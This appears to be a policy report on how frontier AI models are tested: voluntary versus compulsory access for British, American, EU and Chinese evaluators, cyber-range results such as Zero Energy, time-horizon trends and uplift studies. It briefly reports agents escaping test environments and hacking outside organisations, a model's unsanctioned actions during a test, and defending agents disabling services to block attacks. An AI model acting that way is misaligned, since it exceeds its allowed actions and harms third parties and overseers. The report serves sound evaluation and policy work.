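| AISI | Voluntary agreements | Early versions, some without safeguards | The developer's refusal, or American pressure on the developer |
| US centre | Voluntary agreements | Early versions | The developer's refusal |
| EU AI Office | Legal powers under the AI Act | Whatever access the Commission specifies | A developer's decision to keep a model out of the EU |
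| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Public interfaces and open weights | Released models | Blocked accounts, or a developer's decision to keep its weights private |

Voluntary agreements have worked well for AISI. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The US centre also relies on voluntary agreements, although American companies may find it harder to refuse their own government.

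Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models after release, without needing an invitation from their developers. Its February 2026 report covers 13 models, eight Chinese and five American, all available by 31 January. Seven are open-weight, including one American model, Google DeepMind's Gemma 3. The other six, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, are proprietary. The tested version of GPT-5.2 dates from 11 December 2025 and the report from 15 February, so any warning in the report came about two months too late to affect that release.

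The laboratory picked models of different sizes partly to see whether larger ones are riskier. It gives a size for all seven open-weight models but only one of the proprietary ones, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Outsiders cannot extend the comparison to the leading American models because their developers do not publish model sizes.

### The American request of September 2026

American officials had been taking more control over access for months. In June 2026 the United States imposed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that in effect barred foreign users from both, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). In July, two people told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use new frontier models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House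 official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, and made it available only to a set of American organisations. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first model Anthropic had released without submitting it to AISI. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same week.

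Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

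A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. This is partly reasonable, since a model that finds software flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders. But giving a model to an ally's testers is much less risky than releasing it, and those testers might find a flaw the Americans had missed. The official also described the review as "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, either US agencies had already finished reviewing Astra when AISI tested it, or the administration had made an exception.

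On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Butcher, also citing The Telegraph, attributes the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The restored access covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 40 days. Either gap is long enough for AISI to miss the period before a release when its advice is most useful. AISI can test the public version of a model once it is on general sale, but Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5.1 to selected users because of its capabilities, so there was no public version to test.

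The companies may have been willing to give access throughout. Anthropic said that it was working with the US government to give more partners access "as quickly as possible". But if a company can leave an agreement at any time, its government can ask it to leave. When that happened, AISI had no legal claim to access, and Britain regained it through a minister's persuasion. The same US administration could withdraw access again after the next alarming model, and AISI would still have no legal claim to it.

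### Compulsory access in the EU

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require developers to give it access to their models, which AISI can only request. The Commission's AI Office normally requests information first, and may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before asking for the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office can evaluate a model when that information is not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The developer must give the office or its outside experts access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, or face a fine.

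A further regulation sets out the procedure and has been in force since 10 August, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a page from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the Commission to specify the technical means, components and conditions of the access it wants. Under the draft, access could include model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and permission to inspect and modify it, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. A tester with all of these forms of access could run every test described above.

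The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, have it withdrawn, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. But only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. AISI has more than twice as many technical staff. The office will probably rely heavily on the outside experts.

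The first companies to face these powers are OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents left their test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the European Commission also held a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents, according to its *AI scientific panel* page.

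The Commission could open formal investigations in December, though the decision might slip to January, according to a 4 December Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, a question that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised when it broke the story. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Both incidents happened during tests, so on this reading the law doesn't cover them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could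 still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's announcement that enforcement had begun, carried in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, mentions AI acting outside human control among the risks that the rules address. But an announcement cannot widen a legal definition, and the reading that excludes the incidents seems closer to the Act's wording.

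Article 92 gives the AI Office access to general-purpose AI models. If the lawyers are right, a model still in development would not legally be one, so the office could compel access only after release. By then, AISI might have been testing the same model for weeks under a voluntary agreement.

### The British bill

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to bring in binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It had not done so by mid-November 2026, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI would need legislation to gain the power to compel access to models.

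Two other bills could be mistaken for the promised one. According to Butcher, the government planned in October to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to tighten the rules on how companies running critical national infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. The government would learn more about attacks, but AISI would not gain access to models for testing. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to monitor possible precursors. It is a private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, and such bills seldom become law without government support.

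### Should access be voluntary or compulsory?

Speed is a good argument for voluntary access. When a company cooperates, AISI can get automated results on an unreleased model within two weeks. In December, the EU was still assessing companies' replies about incidents they had disclosed in the summer. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Commission is investigating possible offences and has to let the companies answer, but a five-month wait is still too long for a tester who needs results before a release date.

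Supporters also say that testers get deeper access when developers trust them. An engineer who trusts the testers might mention that a late change in training made the model behave oddly, which the testers would not have known to ask about. The Commission, by contrast, has to specify what it wants, so it may receive only that.

Supporters of mandatory access can reply that a law does not prevent voluntary cooperation. According to Agence Europe, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model before the Commission's powers took effect, and the structured dialogue allows for more such offers. Supporters can also argue that voluntary cooperation is not always enough when a company's own failure is under review. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office still had to send formal requests.

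Supporters of voluntary access have a harder time answering concerns about independence. A laboratory that hopes to be invited to test a developer's next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one. The AI Security Institute (AISI) itself argues that much of outside testers' legitimacy comes from being free of conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to test. However, AISI did publish a report in August 2026 on Claude Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions during an AISI test, and Anthropic followed with its own detailed assessment in October. This is good evidence that a voluntary tester can publish findings that embarrass a partner, but weaker evidence about the results that AISI keeps private.

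Compulsory access also covers developers who would never volunteer, and careless developers are probably the least likely to invite testers in. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, but only to models on the EU market. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a similar British law might not have covered it.

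Even if it had, Anthropic would have faced a British order to share the model and an American request not to. It would probably have followed its own government, which had restricted exports of its models three months earlier. A British law would therefore protect AISI against a developer that changes its mind, but much less against the American government.

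## Testing for cyberattack capability

Laboratories can test cyberattack capability more directly than most other dangers, because they can let a model try to break into their own computers and see whether it succeeds. The easiest tests only ask questions about hacking. Harder tests, in order of difficulty, give the model a hacking puzzle, a whole simulated network, or a network with working defences. Realistic tests take much longer to build and run, so laboratories have only a few.

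### Questions and puzzles

A question set is the easiest test to run. A laboratory asks a model hundreds of questions, and a program marks the answers. A low score suggests that the model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score is only weak evidence that the model could carry out an attack, because it may be able to explain a break-in without being able to perform one.

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model has to carry out a break-in itself to find hidden text that it is very unlikely to guess. AISI grades its puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a set of 70: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices with one to three years in the field, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more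 than ten. No model could solve expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Shanghai AI Lab uses puzzles from the public CyBench collection as a stand-in for uplift. Each model works alone on an isolated computer with a set of hacking tools. The models solved easy and medium puzzles quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning or difficult analysis of compiled programs. They usually succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they could not correct their mistakes.

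Testing a model alone on puzzles measures uplift only indirectly, since no person takes part. An expert who can correct the model's mistakes might gain a lot from it even if it can't finish a puzzle alone. A model that finishes the puzzles might still give little help to a novice whose main difficulty is choosing a target or collecting a ransom.

Puzzles also leave out much of what makes real attacks hard. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists their lack of realism, limited complexity and the absence of anyone watching for intruders. AISI first adapted public puzzles, but these weaknesses led it to build its own simulated networks.

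### Time horizons

The percentage of puzzles a model solves is hard to compare over time, because the puzzle set changes and models eventually solve nearly all of it. Testers can instead express a model's capability as a time horizon. They estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then find the task length at which the model succeeds with a chosen probability, usually 50 or 80 per cent.

In an invented example, a model solves 98 per cent of the tasks that take an expert 10 minutes, 80 per cent of those that take 1 hour and 20 per cent of those that take 8 hours. The task length at which it would solve 50 per cent lies between 1 and 8 hours. Testers normally measure task length in doublings, because an extra 10 minutes is a bigger change to a 10-minute task than to an 8-hour one. Eight hours is three doublings of one hour, and 50 per cent is halfway between 80 and 20, so the 50 per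 cent point is one and a half doublings above one hour, which is 60 × 2¹·⁵, or about 170 minutes.

With more than a few task lengths, testers fit an S-shaped curve to all the results. A common form is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time an expert needs, h is the 50 per cent time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Here h is 170 minutes and k is 4/3, and the curve passes through all three of the invented results. The same model has an 80 per cent horizon of just one hour, so two headlines about its "time horizon" could differ almost threefold without either being wrong.

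The 50 per cent horizon depends heavily on the long tasks. If the model solved a third of the 8-hour tasks instead of a fifth, its horizon would rise from just under three hours to four. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, so one more success could cause a change of about that size.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses the stricter 80 per cent level. Experts made timed attempts at over a third of the tasks, and AISI used expert estimates of how long the others would take. Each model could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per task. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

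In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase each year. When any one model was left out, the later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

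AISI also could not measure the horizons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 well, because the models failed almost none of its tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and all six every time once AISI lifted the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon at all. The limit keeps models comparable but understates what they can do, so the horizon is a reasonable measure of progress and a poor estimate of the danger from a well-funded attacker.

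Other organisations have found similar rates of growth. AISI used METR's results on software tasks, a broader skill, to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking since 2024. Lyptus put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours. The similar results make it unlikely that the growth comes from one laboratory's choice of tasks, but all three use much the same method, so they could share its errors.

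### Whole simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or models can practise attacks. To finish one, the attacker has to remember what it has found and decide where to go next. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections, and is used for the 32-step attack that The New York Times described. Another range, "Cooling Tower", is used for a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

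*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's March 2026 study of both ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Models got further with larger budgets, and the best single run reached step 22. No model finished either range, and the newest models averaged fewer than two of the seven steps on the industrial one.

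Within two months models had completed both ranges.

| Model | The Last Ones (32 steps) | Cooling Tower (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of 16 steps, none complete | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts complete, average of 22 steps | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts complete | No completion reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 attempts complete | 3 of 10 attempts complete |

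AISI described GPT-5.5 as the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulations from end to end, so Anthropic's model was not the only one with this ability. The ten attempts per model in the table are too few to rank the two companies. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, one chosen in advance would still lead by at least six to three about 18 per cent of the time. The later version's completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence of improvement, because no model had solved it before.

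Both versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, so the name alone does not identify which one a test result describes.

A partial score on a range doesn't show why the model stopped. A model that stops at step 15 may lack the skill for step 16, or it may have lost track of what it was doing. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office computing that came before the industrial equipment, so the test didn't show whether it could attack that equipment. Estimates of how long a human expert would need are also rough. AISI's March study estimated 14 hours for The Last Ones, and its later publications estimate 20.

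AISI built both ranges with no one defending the network and little defensive software, and the model can set off alarms without consequence. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. A model that completes The Last Ones can probably attack a small, poorly defended company once it has access to the network. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended one.

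### PACEbench and the capability ceiling

Shanghai AI Lab tests autonomy with PACEbench, which has 32 environments in four scenarios. The benchmark is designed to avoid the "presumption of guilt", its term for the assumption in most puzzles that every target has a weakness. A model that knows there is a flaw will keep looking until it finds one, while a real attacker has to decide which machines are worth the effort.

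| Scenario | Environments | What the model faces | Weight | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | One machine with one known weakness | 0.2 | 0.59 |
| B | 7 | Several machines, in most set-ups a mix of weak and sound ones | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| C | 5 | Machines it can reach only through others | 0.3 | 0.133 |
| D | 3 | A website behind an up-to-date firewall | 0.2 | 0.333 |

Scenario A uses real weaknesses from public records, and the laboratory judges how hard some of them are by how many people solve them on a training website. A model gets five attempts at each environment, with up to 80 steps per attempt in scenario A and 150 in the other scenarios. The overall score is a weighted sum of the scores from the four scenarios.

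Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest of the ten models, at 0.335. It solved 10 of the 17 single machines, but the secure machines in scenario B distracted it and most of the others. GPT-5.2 was second with 0.280, and no other model reached 0.2. All four models that the laboratory classes as reasoning models beat all six that it classes as standard, but the lowest reasoning model scored 0.170 and the highest standard model 0.166. The result also depends on classing Gemini-3-Pro and Grok-4 as standard, which is debatable.

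No model completed a whole chain. Scenario C had five environments, so one complete success would have scored 0.2. The best score was 0.133, which must therefore include partial credit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Pro broke into the first machine in the hardest chain, then lost sight of the overall goal or failed to use what they had found. Shanghai AI Lab concluded that models could handle single tasks but could not plan a full attack.

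Its report contradicts itself about the defended websites. According to the text, every model failed on all three, but the table of scores shows one success each for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1. The table is probably right, because the overall scores include those successes. The text may come from an earlier round of testing, since its conclusion mentions seven models instead of ten. Someone who read only the text would think that the defences had stopped every model.

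The ceiling was real in January 2026, when the laboratory stopped adding models. AISI's study of models up to February, which used a different design and larger budgets, also found none that could finish a range. In April, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a much longer chain than any in PACEbench. The scores still stand for the models that the laboratory tested, but they no longer show the limit of what AI can do.

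### Repairing weaknesses with the same models

The ability to find weaknesses also helps defenders. Shanghai AI Lab tested this by pitting an attacking AI agent (the red team) against a defending one (the blue team), both running on the same model. The red agent attacks a web application and reports the faulty file, the cause and the steps to reproduce the attack. The blue agent uses the report to find and repair the fault in the source code. The laboratory then restarts the application, checks whether the attack still succeeds and whether the application still works, and begins another round.

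A repair counts as a success only if it passes both checks. An agent can stop any attack by deleting the feature under attack, and agents often did this when the laboratory had them cooperate without an adversary. Up to 60 per cent of their repairs disabled the service. The red and blue agents started with a lower success rate than the cooperating agents but overtook them by the third round, when they reached 80 per cent. By the fifth round they reached 90 per cent without disrupting the service, and they used 18 per cent fewer tokens.

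Specific attack reports seem to explain most of the improvement, since the blue agent learns from them where to look. But the blue agent repairs only what the red agent can break, and because both agents use the same model, they may overlook the same weaknesses. A defence that succeeds 90 per cent of the time against this attacker could succeed much less often against a newer model.

### Zero Energy, a network with defences

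After April, AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents in one of them acted against real people. The institute resumed most testing around the start of October.

On 1 December, AISI published results from its hardest range, Zero Energy. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for corporate work, administration and research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the range has automatic protection on individual computers, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a separate workstation for administrators. The model starts with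 a connection to the network but no password, and must gain administrator control of the research section.

Unlike in The Last Ones, AISI did not plant a way into Zero Energy, so nobody knew beforehand whether one existed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

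GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra finished 11 and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95 per cent confidence that the true success rate on this cyber range is at least 78 per cent. The five hours in Constantin's headline probably refers to a fast run, because the median was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours, at a cost of $429, and a criminal group could easily afford either sum.

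Zero Energy still falls short of a well-defended company in several ways.

- **Nobody responded to the attack.** The protective software worked automatically, but there was no security team and no AI defender to investigate an alert and cut off the intruder.
- **One layer of protection was missing.** AISI turned off a set of Windows security features that did not work well inside the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
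- **The models had an unintended head start.** A mistake in the router's settings let them reach protected machines without breaking into the outer ones first.
- **The network was unusual.** It was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. It also had no real users and none of the old equipment that accumulates in a real company.

Of these, the head start probably most weakens the claim that the models broke a hardened network, because it removed a stage of the attack. The lack of users and old equipment probably made the range harder to attack than a real company in some respects, since careless staff and forgotten machines give attackers openings. AISI also tested the models without the cyber safeguards that ordinary OpenAI customers would face.

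### Do undefended tests predict harm in defended networks?

Results on easier tests were a poor guide to which model would break Zero Energy. The security company Irregular tested two of the same models on individual network attack challenges, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average scores of 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. When a test is nearly too easy for both models, their scores can be close even if their abilities are very different.

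The undefended ranges were more useful as an early warning. Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April, and by early September AISI was already testing GPT-6 Astra, which could attack a better-defended network. This is a single case, and the next step may take longer, but it is a good reason to set a warning threshold on an undefended range instead of waiting until a model can complete a defended one.

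Irregular's overall verdict seems to conflict with AISI's. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two organisations probably mean different things by "hardened". Irregular's results also suggest what Zero Energy left out. On evasion, the skill of getting past security measures unnoticed, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent, barely above the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. Evasion helps little on a range where no one responds to alarms, but it would matter on a staffed network.

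*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI) cites sceptics who noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch did not cause a catastrophe. Software makers were issuing patches at a record rate in September, but attacks had still not risen comparably, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). These observations are fair evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but weaker evidence about the models' ability, because the public versions have safeguards and criminals need time to adopt new tools.

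Two months later, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers used software that security testers had written for legitimate exercises, together with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months. The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave attackers no new abilities. AI mainly made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

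These attacks resemble The Last Ones more than Zero Energy, so results on an undefended range predict harm fairly well for the many organisations that neglect basic security. A bank with security staff working overnight may not face the same danger. The median successful run on Zero Energy took between 15 and 43 hours, depending on the model, which might be long enough for those staff to notice and respond.

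David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, is less hopeful about defence. Martin reports that Chismon thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that attacks will probably grow as automated defences struggle to keep up. After the Zero Energy results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) extended the warning from organisations with weak security to all organisations.

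Real systems would make a better test, but a laboratory can attack only those whose owners agree, so AISI started with its own. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which models looked for configuration mistakes in the institute's cloud systems. The exercise tested whether models can find faults in a working system, which helps its owner repair them, but not whether models could exploit those faults while defenders tried to stop them.

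AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. The Zero Energy range has automatic protection but no incident response. Repeating the test with a staffed security team, and again with an AI defender, would show how much of GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record depends on no one responding to alerts.

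## Measuring help with weapons and the power to persuade

A laboratory can test a model's hacking by letting it attack a simulated network, but it cannot let a model build a weapon or swing an election. The harm from weapons and propaganda also depends on people, because someone has to make the weapon or believe the message. Testers therefore try to measure how much a model changes what people can do or what they believe.

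Laboratories can directly measure how much a model helps people with weapons or changes their opinions by recruiting people and giving some of them the model. These studies take time and money, so laboratories often use substitutes, such as an exam on laboratory work or a second model whose opinions the first one tries to change. AISI has run studies with people for both risks, while Shanghai AI Laboratory has relied more on substitutes.

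### Uplift, with a worked example

Uplift is how much an AI model improves a person's performance of a harmful task "beyond what conventional tools already enable" (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026). Vaccaro, Song and colleagues want it to become a core measure of AI safety. Uplift can be negative if the model's advice misleads people.

To measure uplift, researchers usually divide volunteers at random into two groups, give only one group the model, and set both the same task. Suppose each group has 50 people, and 20 per cent of the control group succeed, compared with 35 per cent of the assisted group. (Thirty-five per cent of 50 is 17.5 people, which is impossible but keeps the numbers round.) The difference is 15 percentage points, and the ratio is 35/20, or 1.75. The uncertainty in the difference is

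standard error = √(0.20 × 0.80/50 + 0.35 × 0.65/50) ≈ 0.088

The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 17 points, either side of the estimate, from −2 to +32 points. The interval for the ratio of success rates runs from about 0.9 to 3.4. The model might therefore have no effect or more than triple the success rate. To have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a true uplift of 15 points from zero, researchers would need about 140 people in each group.

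Most studies are smaller than that. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run uplift studies or were running them in the summer of 2025. The experts discussed 16 studies. The median study had 110 participants, barely more than the 100 in the example, and only three had more than 1,000.

Readers need both the difference and the ratio. A model that raises the success rate from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent multiplies it by five but adds only 0.4 percentage points. That small increase could still matter a great deal if thousands of people try and one success could kill many others.

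### AISI's tests in biology and chemistry

The AISI tests that take the fewest resources to run are two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. Models first outscored the biology experts in early 2024. By late 2025 their scores were up to 60 per cent higher than the experts', which works out at a score of about 61 per cent.

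Some of the questions describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask for help. Experts scored 44 per cent on the biology questions of this kind, and the best models scored about 83 per cent. A perfect score would be only about a fifth higher, so the questions are nearly too easy for these models. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that "knowledge alone is far from sufficient" to match the support a PhD researcher gives in the laboratory.

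Longer tasks come closer to that kind of support. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, December 2024) describes AISI's method. The model writes a full protocol (step-by-step instructions for an experiment), a task that would take a human expert several hours. AI judges score the protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means it lacks something essential. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024.

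An AI judge might give a high score to a protocol that reads well but would fail in practice. AISI therefore had some of the protocols checked in a real laboratory, which makes its scores more credible than automated marking alone would. The scores for the other protocols still depend on the judges.

AISI also tests whether models can interpret photographs, because a novice may not know how to describe what has gone wrong. The questions come from problems beginners have when following a protocol, such as contamination or a confusing instrument reading. Models first beat experts on these questions in mid-2025, but were less reliable on tasks with many parts. In one biological design task, agents could find the information they needed online but struggled to complete the whole design.

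Unlike these tests, some AISI studies include the people who would use the advice. In one, non-experts who used frontier models to write a protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Odds are successes divided by failures, so multiplying the odds by 4.7 multiplies the success rate by less than that. If 20 per cent of the control group succeeded, their odds were 1 to 4, and multiplying by 4.7 gives a success rate of 54 per cent, or 2.7 times as high. Success could also remain rare with the same ratio. If only 2 per cent of the control group succeeded, the assisted group's rate would be about 9 per cent.

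Writing a feasible protocol is also easier than carrying it out. In AISI's internal laboratory studies, novices using a model could succeed at hard practical tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. This suggests that the model helped, but the most determined participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder. AISI has described these studies only briefly and hopes to publish more of the results.

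### Shanghai's automated tests

Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 report used three automated tests of biological and chemical risk. One measures whether a model can find errors in a biological protocol, a skill that could remove a technical barrier for an attacker. The other two, one for biology and one for chemistry, measure what a model knows about hazardous subjects, how well it reasons about them, and whether it refuses inappropriate requests for that knowledge.

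Dangerous knowledge and refusal need separate scores because a model with dangerous knowledge, unlike one without it, is safe only as long as it keeps refusing to share it. Of the 18 models in the report, 13 are open-weight, so an attacker can remove their refusals. For those models, the knowledge score is a better measure of the danger than the refusal score.

In its summary, the laboratory rates the troubleshooting results one step less worrying than those from the two knowledge tests. AISI found that every frontier model it tested in 2025 beat experts at troubleshooting, but the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The questions were different, and AISI was tracking the best models available. The Shanghai group included models with as few as seven billion parameters, and a weak result from a small model is little evidence about the danger from a large one.

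The Shanghai tests are easy to repeat on each new model, unlike studies with volunteers. But, like the laboratory's hacking puzzles, they involve no people, so they cannot be used to estimate uplift. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had reached its yellow line. To settle the matter, it would have needed to know how much the models' answers help an actual person, which a better score on the same tests would not have shown.

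### The American draft on uplift

The US centre is trying to make uplift studies more consistent. On 24 November 2026 it published a draft, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" in the title means AI, as does "super intelligence" in the centre's name.

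The document, which covers tests on people, is an initial public draft, so its advice may change. The centre's earlier draft, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks, which are cheaper tests that a program can run and mark. NIST's notice for that draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge" and invites their voluntary adoption.

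Uplift studies need agreed practices for choosing a control group. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies give the control group basic internet search, while others allow access to human experts or other software. Suppose that 20 per cent of people succeed at a task with a search engine, 35 per cent with a free open-weight model and 45 per cent with a new commercial model. The new model's uplift is 25 percentage points over the search engine but 10 over the free model. Both figures are correct, and a developer could choose to report the smaller one.

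The comparison also shifts over time. If testers always compare a new model with the latest free one, the uplift may look small every year while the number of people who can do something dangerous keeps growing. One of the experts called this a "boiling frog" problem. Testers could avoid it by reporting two comparisons, one with the tools available now and one with a fixed set from an earlier year.

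A model can also change while a study is under way. A researcher planning a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If this happens halfway through a three-month study, early and late participants have in effect used different models. Developers could prevent this by keeping one version available until the study ends.

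Members of the control group can also cheat by opening a chatbot on their phones, which makes the uplift look smaller than it is. Researchers can lend them restricted laptops, or offer an amnesty at the end and exclude the data of anyone who admits to cheating.

The choice of participants is harder to fix, because researchers cannot recruit terrorists. They use students or professionals instead, whose motives and persistence may be quite different. Results also depend on how skilled participants are with AI. One expert, who worked at an AI company, expected a complete beginner to gain little from a model at first and perhaps much more after six months of practice. A reassuring result could therefore go out of date as users gain experience, even if the model stays the same.

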